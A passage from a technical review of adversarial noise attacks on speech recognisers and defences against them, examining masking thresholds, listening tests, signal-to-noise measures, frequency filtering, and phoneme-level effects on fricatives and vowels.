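Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, 2025) set a stricter limit on added noise because listeners in earlier studies had still detected masked perturbations. They lowered the masking thresholds by 12 dB, which allows about a sixteenth of the noise power, and accounted for masking before and after a sound. They attacked programs that remove background noise from speech, not speech recognisers. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers heard 12 pairs of clips and, for each pair, had to say which clip matched a third. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

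That difference was not statistically significant under the conservative test the researchers chose, though they acknowledge that it might have been under a less conservative one. Scores also varied considerably between listeners and clips. The noise was evidently hard to hear, but the listening test was too small to establish that nobody could hear it. In simulated rooms, the researchers had to relax the limit to 6 dB below the thresholds, and slight crackling became audible.

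Papers from 2026 make more modest claims about concealment. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) still uses masking thresholds, but describes a perturbation below them as imperceptible only in theory. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) reports a study with 200 participants, of whom 55.6% mistook altered audio played in a physical setting for harmless audio. The recordings were music, so the result is weak evidence about speech sounds. Judging audio harmless is also different from not hearing the added noise, since someone can hear an odd noise in a song without finding it suspicious.

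*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) departs most clearly from the requirement that added noise be inaudible. A speech tokenizer converts sound into units that a language model can process. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on several speech encoders, with a penalty for noise above the masking threshold, and tested them on nine recognisers. On English recordings of many speakers, the perturbations raised the average word error rate from 2.6% to 81.9%. Slightly stronger random noise raised it only to 5.2%.

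Twenty volunteers compared altered versions of four utterances with the originals and rated the sound quality from 0 to 5. The mean opinion score was 3.01 (95% confidence interval ±0.28). Zhang and colleagues regard scores above 3 as acceptable, but this result is borderline because the interval extends down to 2.73 and four utterances are a small sample. They liken the noise to that of a typical café or street and state that they were not aiming for "true imperceptibility". The words remained clear, scoring 4.32 for content.

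None of these listening tests gives separate results for fricatives, stops and vowels.

### Why overall signal-to-noise ratio predicts audibility poorly

The overall SNR is the same wherever in the sentence a given noise falls, even though the noise may be audible in one place and not in another. Suppose a perturbation consists of 65 milliseconds of noise at 40 dB around 540 Hz. During the vowel of "she" in the earlier example, it would be 7 dB below the threshold and inaudible. In a silent closure, little would cover the same noise once the masking from the previous sound had faded.

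Local SNR accounts for when noise occurs but not for its frequency. Noise at 500 Hz and noise at 6,000 Hz can have the same local SNR over an /s/, but the /s/ will hide the 6,000 Hz noise far better. Mean squared error, which Abdullah and colleagues used to judge how intelligible altered speech remained, accounts for neither timing nor frequency.

Schönherr and colleagues measured how far the perturbations exceeded the hearing thresholds, averaged over all times and frequencies, and compared recordings made with different limits:

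| Permitted excess over the thresholds | Average excess | Overall SNR |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.11 dB | 15.88 dB |
| 40 dB | 6.53 dB | 17.93 dB |
| 20 dB | 5.49 dB | 21.76 dB |
| 0 dB | 3.05 dB | 19.38 dB |

The recordings with a 20 dB allowance had the highest SNR, but those with no allowance had the lowest average excess. Listeners rated the recordings with no allowance slightly higher on average, which favours average excess over SNR as a measure, although only their advantage over the 40 dB recordings was statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because the SNR figures cover only successful attacks, whereas the average excess covers every recording.

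Zhang and colleagues report a more extreme example. Two earlier methods they tested for comparison had SNRs of 12.9 and −2.4 dB on the English recordings, a roughly 34-fold difference in noise power. Listeners rated their sound quality almost equally, at 2.67 and 2.63, but they rated the method with the lower SNR much worse for clarity of content (3.32 against 4.29) and similarity to the original voice (1.66 against 3.98).

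Some of that 15 dB gap may not be noise in the ordinary sense, because the method with the lower SNR reconstructs the speech from an altered internal representation instead of adding a quiet signal to it. Any mismatch between the new wave and the old one then counts as noise, even if it is inaudible. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that delaying a recording by a few milliseconds can produce a very large squared error while leaving the speech almost as intelligible as the original.

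Average excess over the threshold is a better way to compare classes of sounds. An experimenter could calculate it separately for sibilants, weak fricatives, closures, bursts and vowels in a hand-labelled collection such as TIMIT, using frames short enough to separate a closure from the vowel beside it. Listeners could then check the calculation by trying to detect equal amounts of noise in each class.

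## What retraining and filtering change

Attackers can use a masking threshold to find where noise will go unheard, and defenders can use it to choose which parts of a recording to delete before recognition. Such defences, like changes in training, also test what causes a recogniser's weaknesses. If a recogniser makes fewer errors on fricatives after an engineer changes one factor, that factor contributed to the weakness. This holds only if nothing else changed and researchers counted the errors on each class of phoneme before and after, which few studies have done.

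### Deleting what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, added two filters to Kaldi, the recogniser in the earlier attack that used MP3 hearing thresholds. The first filter compares each point in the spectrum with the threshold and keeps it only if

S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

where S is the strength of the recording at time n and frequency k, H is the hearing threshold and Φ is a margin in decibels. At Φ = 0 the filter deletes only what the hearing model classes as inaudible, and with a larger Φ it also deletes some audible sound. The second filter discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The researchers then trained Kaldi from scratch on about 81 hours of newspaper sentences filtered in this way.

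They tested the result with a white-box attack that accounted for both filters. The goal was to make Kaldi transcribe each of 50 short recordings as the same chosen sentence, with no limit on the added noise. The signal-to-noise ratios below are averages over 16-millisecond segments of the recordings for which the attack succeeded.

| Version of Kaldi | Word error rate, unaltered speech | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
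|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, attack without masking | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Unfiltered, attack with masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

Kaldi remained easy to fool after a filter removed the inaudible parts of the recording, where an attacker could hide noise. Every attack still succeeded at this setting (Φ = 0), although it needed about 5 dB more noise than the masked attack on the unfiltered version. Successful attacks became rare only when the filter also removed audible sound, which reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

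Eisenhofer and colleagues report that their defence forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That average comes from comparing the 37 successful attacks on unfiltered Kaldi with the only two that succeeded at Φ = 12 dB, so it is a rough estimate.

In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of six recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. They heard the original of each recording, a deliberately degraded version and four adversarial versions. Which version they heard accounted for about 76% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers conclude from this that the defence makes the adversarial noise audible. This is very likely true for the strictest filter they tested, because the noise was stronger than the speech. But the 76% includes the difference between the original and the degraded version, which people would have heard regardless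 of how well the defence worked.

When the researchers also tested the unmodified Kaldi on filtered speech, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. They take this as evidence that ordinary recognisers rely on inaudible sound. A simpler explanation is that the filter leaves gaps in the spectrum that were absent from Kaldi's training data. When they trained a version on speech with the same gaps, its error rate was 6.50%, so the inaudible parts contain little information needed for recognition.

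Another 400 attacks used target sentences of different lengths. The more phones the attacker had to impose per second of recording, the more noise the attack needed, up to about 12 phones a second. This supports the idea that length explains how the target phrases ranked in the study by Dar and colleagues.

None of these results are broken down by class of sound, although the filter probably affects the classes differently. In Johnston's calculation, a flat hiss can hide noise that is at least 5.5 dB quieter than the hiss. Raising that threshold by 12 dB puts it 6.5 dB above the hiss, so the filter would delete most of the hiss. In the worked example for the vowel of "she", the raised threshold would still be 1 dB below the level of the band, and the strong harmonics would survive. Kaldi's filter uses a different hearing model, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that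 the extra word errors at Φ = 12 dB may come largely from sounds like /f/ and "th". Counting the errors by phone would show whether they do.

Filters of this kind are also designed for attacks that add noise to the sound wave. In June 2026, researchers reported that defences designed for such noise were less effective against attacks that alter learned speech features, the vectors a model computes from the sound, and then convert them back into audio.

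### What a frequency limit costs fricatives

A filter that cuts high frequencies removes almost none of a vowel's energy. *UDSS-BWE* (2026), a paper on restoring missing high frequencies to speech, cites measurements showing that in vowels and other voiced speech, the band from 5 to 10 kHz is typically 30 to 45 dB weaker than the whole sound, which is at most a thousandth of the energy.

Fricatives can lose much more to filtering. *Acoustic characteristics of English fricatives* (Jongman, Wayland and Wong, 2000) measured 2,880 syllables from 20 American speakers and found the frequency at which each fricative was strongest. The last column of the table comes from *Phonetic Classification on Wide-Band and Telephone Quality Speech* (Chigier, 1992), which tested a much older recogniser on TIMIT and on a copy of TIMIT sent over real telephone lines. Those lines pass roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz.

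| Fricatives | Average peak | Level of the unvoiced one relative to the next vowel | Accuracy lost on the telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| /f/, /v/ | 7,733 Hz | −20.8 dB | 29 points for /f/ |
| "th" (both kinds) | 7,470 Hz | −21.9 dB | No significant loss |
| /s/, /z/ | 6,839 Hz | −11.0 dB | 22 points for /s/, 15 for /z/ |
| "sh", "zh" | 3,820 Hz | −9.9 dB | No significant loss |

Kaldi's limit of 7,000 Hz removes the average peak of /f/ and "th" and only just keeps that of /s/. Losing the peak of /f/ and "th" matters less than losing a strong peak would, because their spectra are nearly flat and the peak is only slightly stronger than the rest. A limit of 5,000 Hz would remove the peak of /s/ but keep that of "sh". A recogniser could still distinguish the two, since a hiss with a strong peak near 4,000 Hz would have to be "sh". A limit of 3,000 Hz would remove all four peaks.

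When Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained Kaldi with an upper limit of 3,000 Hz and no other filter, its word error rate rose only from 5.90% to 6.18%. At 130 words a minute, the 42-minute test contains about 5,500 words, so the increase is about 15 errors. With a limit of 4,000 Hz, the rate was 5.87%. Each figure is the best of three training runs, so differences this small may be chance.

Chigier's results measure losses on individual sounds, which are not visible in word scores. The classifier received one phone at a time, already cut out of the recording, and could not use the surrounding words. Its accuracy over all sounds fell from 74.8% to 66.5%. The losses do not come from unfamiliar input, because a separate version was trained on telephone speech. The four largest significant losses were all in obstruents (/f/, /g/, /k/ and /s/), and the only vowel with a significant loss was the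 r-coloured one of "bird". Sonorant consonants also lost accuracy, with /m/ falling 18 points and /r/ 17.

This is the clearest case of an outside change widening the gap between obstruents and vowels. It agrees with the listening experiments, in which /s/ was robust until the noise covered high frequencies. But a telephone line also adds noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the missing frequencies. The loss for /s/ fits the frequency limit well, while the losses for /g/ and /k/ are harder to attribute because other sounds with high-frequency cues, such as /t/, had no significant losses. The 2023 study by Loweimi and colleagues is better suited to this question because it examines frequency bands and telephone speech separately for each broad class.

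Without retraining, a narrow frequency band can increase errors far more. *Investigating Sibilant Fricative Representation in Bangla Telemedicine Speech* (2026) used 20 recorded consultations between doctors and patients in Dhaka, converted each to 55 sampling rates and sent them all to the same version of Wit. At 8,000 samples a second, which keeps frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, the word error rate was 33.8%. It fell to 23.2% at 18,750 samples a second and then levelled off.

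Wit therefore performed about ten points worse under the same 4,000 Hz limit, while the retrained Kaldi did not get measurably worse. Retraining may account for much of that difference, but conversation is also harder to guess from context than newspaper text. The researchers also chose consultations that contained medical words with /s/-like sounds, which would tend to enlarge the effect. Their result shows that bandwidth matters for Wit. It is consistent with lost fricatives, but does not demonstrate that they caused the errors, because the researchers did not count errors by phoneme.

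Narrowing the band also did little to stop attacks. With no masking filter and a band from 300 to 5,000 Hz, 18 of 20 attacks on Kaldi succeeded, the same number as with a band up to 7,000 Hz and with almost the same amount of noise. Lowering the upper limit to 3,000 Hz reduced the successes to 11. The attacker evidently did not depend on the high frequencies where /s/ conceals noise best.

### Perturbing phoneme representations during training

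Adversarial training exposes a recogniser to perturbations while it learns. For each recording x with transcript y, a program first looks for the perturbation δ that increases the recogniser's loss L (its penalty for errors) the most, within a size limit ε. It then adjusts the recogniser's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed input:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ], with |δ| ≤ ε

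Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation from the sound wave to an internal stage of the recogniser. A network that stays fixed during this training turns the recording x into a sequence of vectors T(x) representing phoneme-like units, and the program adds the perturbation δ to those vectors, giving T(x) + δ instead of x + δ. This slightly shifts the representation of every sound rather than swapping one phoneme for another, and the size limit is the same for a /t/ as for a vowel.

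The full method also uses ordinary data augmentation, which alters the training recordings with added noise, echo, shifted pitch, missing frequency bands or short silences. The program searches for perturbations that affect the original and the altered recording similarly. The researchers trained on 100 hours of audiobooks and tested on eight other collections, including meetings, lectures and noisy speech.

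| Training | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 36.47% |
| Perturbed phoneme representations | 35.18% |
| Augmentation only | 34.18% |
| Both | 32.58% |

The perturbations alone gained 1.3 points and augmentation alone 2.3. Together they gained 3.9, slightly more than the sum. Accuracy on audiobooks hardly changed.

An earlier method that perturbs the sound wave had a reported average error rate of 36.24%, which would make the full method 3.7 points better. However, the eight results published for the earlier method average 35.0%, so the advantage is closer to 2.4 points. More than two-thirds of that comes from one collection of noisy speech, where the full method's error rate was 32.7% and the earlier method's was 46.1%. On the other seven collections, the average advantage is less than a point.

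These are gains in average robustness to new speakers and recording conditions. Despite the method's name, Qi and colleagues do not report attacks on the finished recogniser. They also do not break down errors by phoneme, so the improvement could come entirely from vowels, entirely from obstruents or from better guesses at words. An experimenter could investigate the cause by perturbing only the obstruents in one training run and only the sonorants in another, then comparing which errors fell.

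### Smaller penalties for near misses

Ordinary training penalises a model equally for transcribing /p/ as /t/ and for transcribing it as a vowel. Zhou, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate Phonetic Error Detection Through Phoneme Similarity Modeling*, made the penalty depend on how similar the two sounds are. They wanted a recogniser for language learners and patients that transcribes what a person actually said, including any mistakes.

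They first scored the similarity of every pair of phonemes. The best of their three methods used the estimated positions of the tongue, lips and other speech organs. Each phoneme then has a soft label, a list of numbers that gives most weight to the phoneme itself and some to its neighbours. One part of the loss is the squared difference between the soft label and the model's probabilities, summed over all phonemes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the soft label for /p/ is 0.6 for /p/, 0.3 for /t/ and 0.1 for the vowel of "she". A model that is certain of its answer receives these penalties:

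| Answer | Ordinary label (1, 0, 0) | Soft label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| /p/ | 0 | 0.26 |
| /t/ | 2 | 0.86 |
| Vowel of "she" | 2 | 1.26 |

The model receives a small penalty even when it predicts /p/ correctly and with complete certainty, because the loss reaches zero only when its probabilities match the soft label. The other part of the loss applies the same idea to CTC by giving the model partial credit for probability it assigns to similar phonemes.

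On synthetic speech with deliberate pronunciation errors, the phone error rate fell from 18.31% to 14.81% with the first part, to 16.14% with the second and to 12.37% with both. This measure still counts a near miss as a full error, so the improvement is not merely a result of more lenient scoring.

The researchers also report an articulatory error rate (AER), which fell from 17.42% to 10.53%. A separate model estimates the position of the speech organs in each frame of the recording, and the AER is the share of frames in which that position is too far from the usual one for the phoneme:

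AER = (number of frames with ‖aₜ − r(yₜ)‖ > τ) / (number of frames)

Here aₜ is the estimated position in frame t and r(yₜ) is the reference position for phoneme yₜ. The score changes when the recogniser changes, so yₜ must be the phoneme that the recogniser returned. The limit τ is half the distance between the two most dissimilar phonemes. With a limit this large, many confusions between neighbouring sounds would not count as errors. If the positions describe only the tongue and lips, confusing /s/ with /z/ would not count either, since the two differ mainly in voicing. The AER is also less independent than the phone error rate, because the similarity scores used in training came from the same reference positions.

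Zhou and colleagues report separate results for vowels and consonants only for the new training. The phone error rate was 10.15% on the test set with altered vowels and 13.62% on the one with altered consonants. Without the same figures for ordinary training, we can't tell which class improved more. The researchers suggest that vowels did better because the speech synthesiser pronounced the altered vowels more convincingly. If so, the gap is weak evidence about human speech. On real recordings, the error rate ranged from 26.67% for non-native readers to 38.63% for people with a form of dementia that affects language, again with no comparison to ordinary training.

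### Training aimed at one class

No defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been scored by phoneme class. Most comparisons of phoneme classes before and after a change in training measure accuracy on ordinary speech. For example, when Loweimi and colleagues pretrained their TIMIT models, accuracy improved more for consonants than for vowels. But that pretraining changed the amount of speech, the number of voices and the variety of words all at once.

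Loweimi and colleagues propose more targeted changes, either augmenting the training recordings for one class or giving errors on that class more weight in the loss. Hernandez and colleagues improved the recognition of affricates with a system that used such weights, but that system also derived its features differently.

Testing the two changes separately could distinguish causes of error that are otherwise hard to tell apart. Affricates are a good test because they are both rare and error-prone. If their errors fell when only their weight in the loss increased, the training data already contained enough examples, but those examples had counted too little in the loss. If errors fell only after training included affricates from new speakers and in new words, the data had lacked variety. If neither change helped, the more likely causes would be the labels, the input features or the sounds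 themselves.
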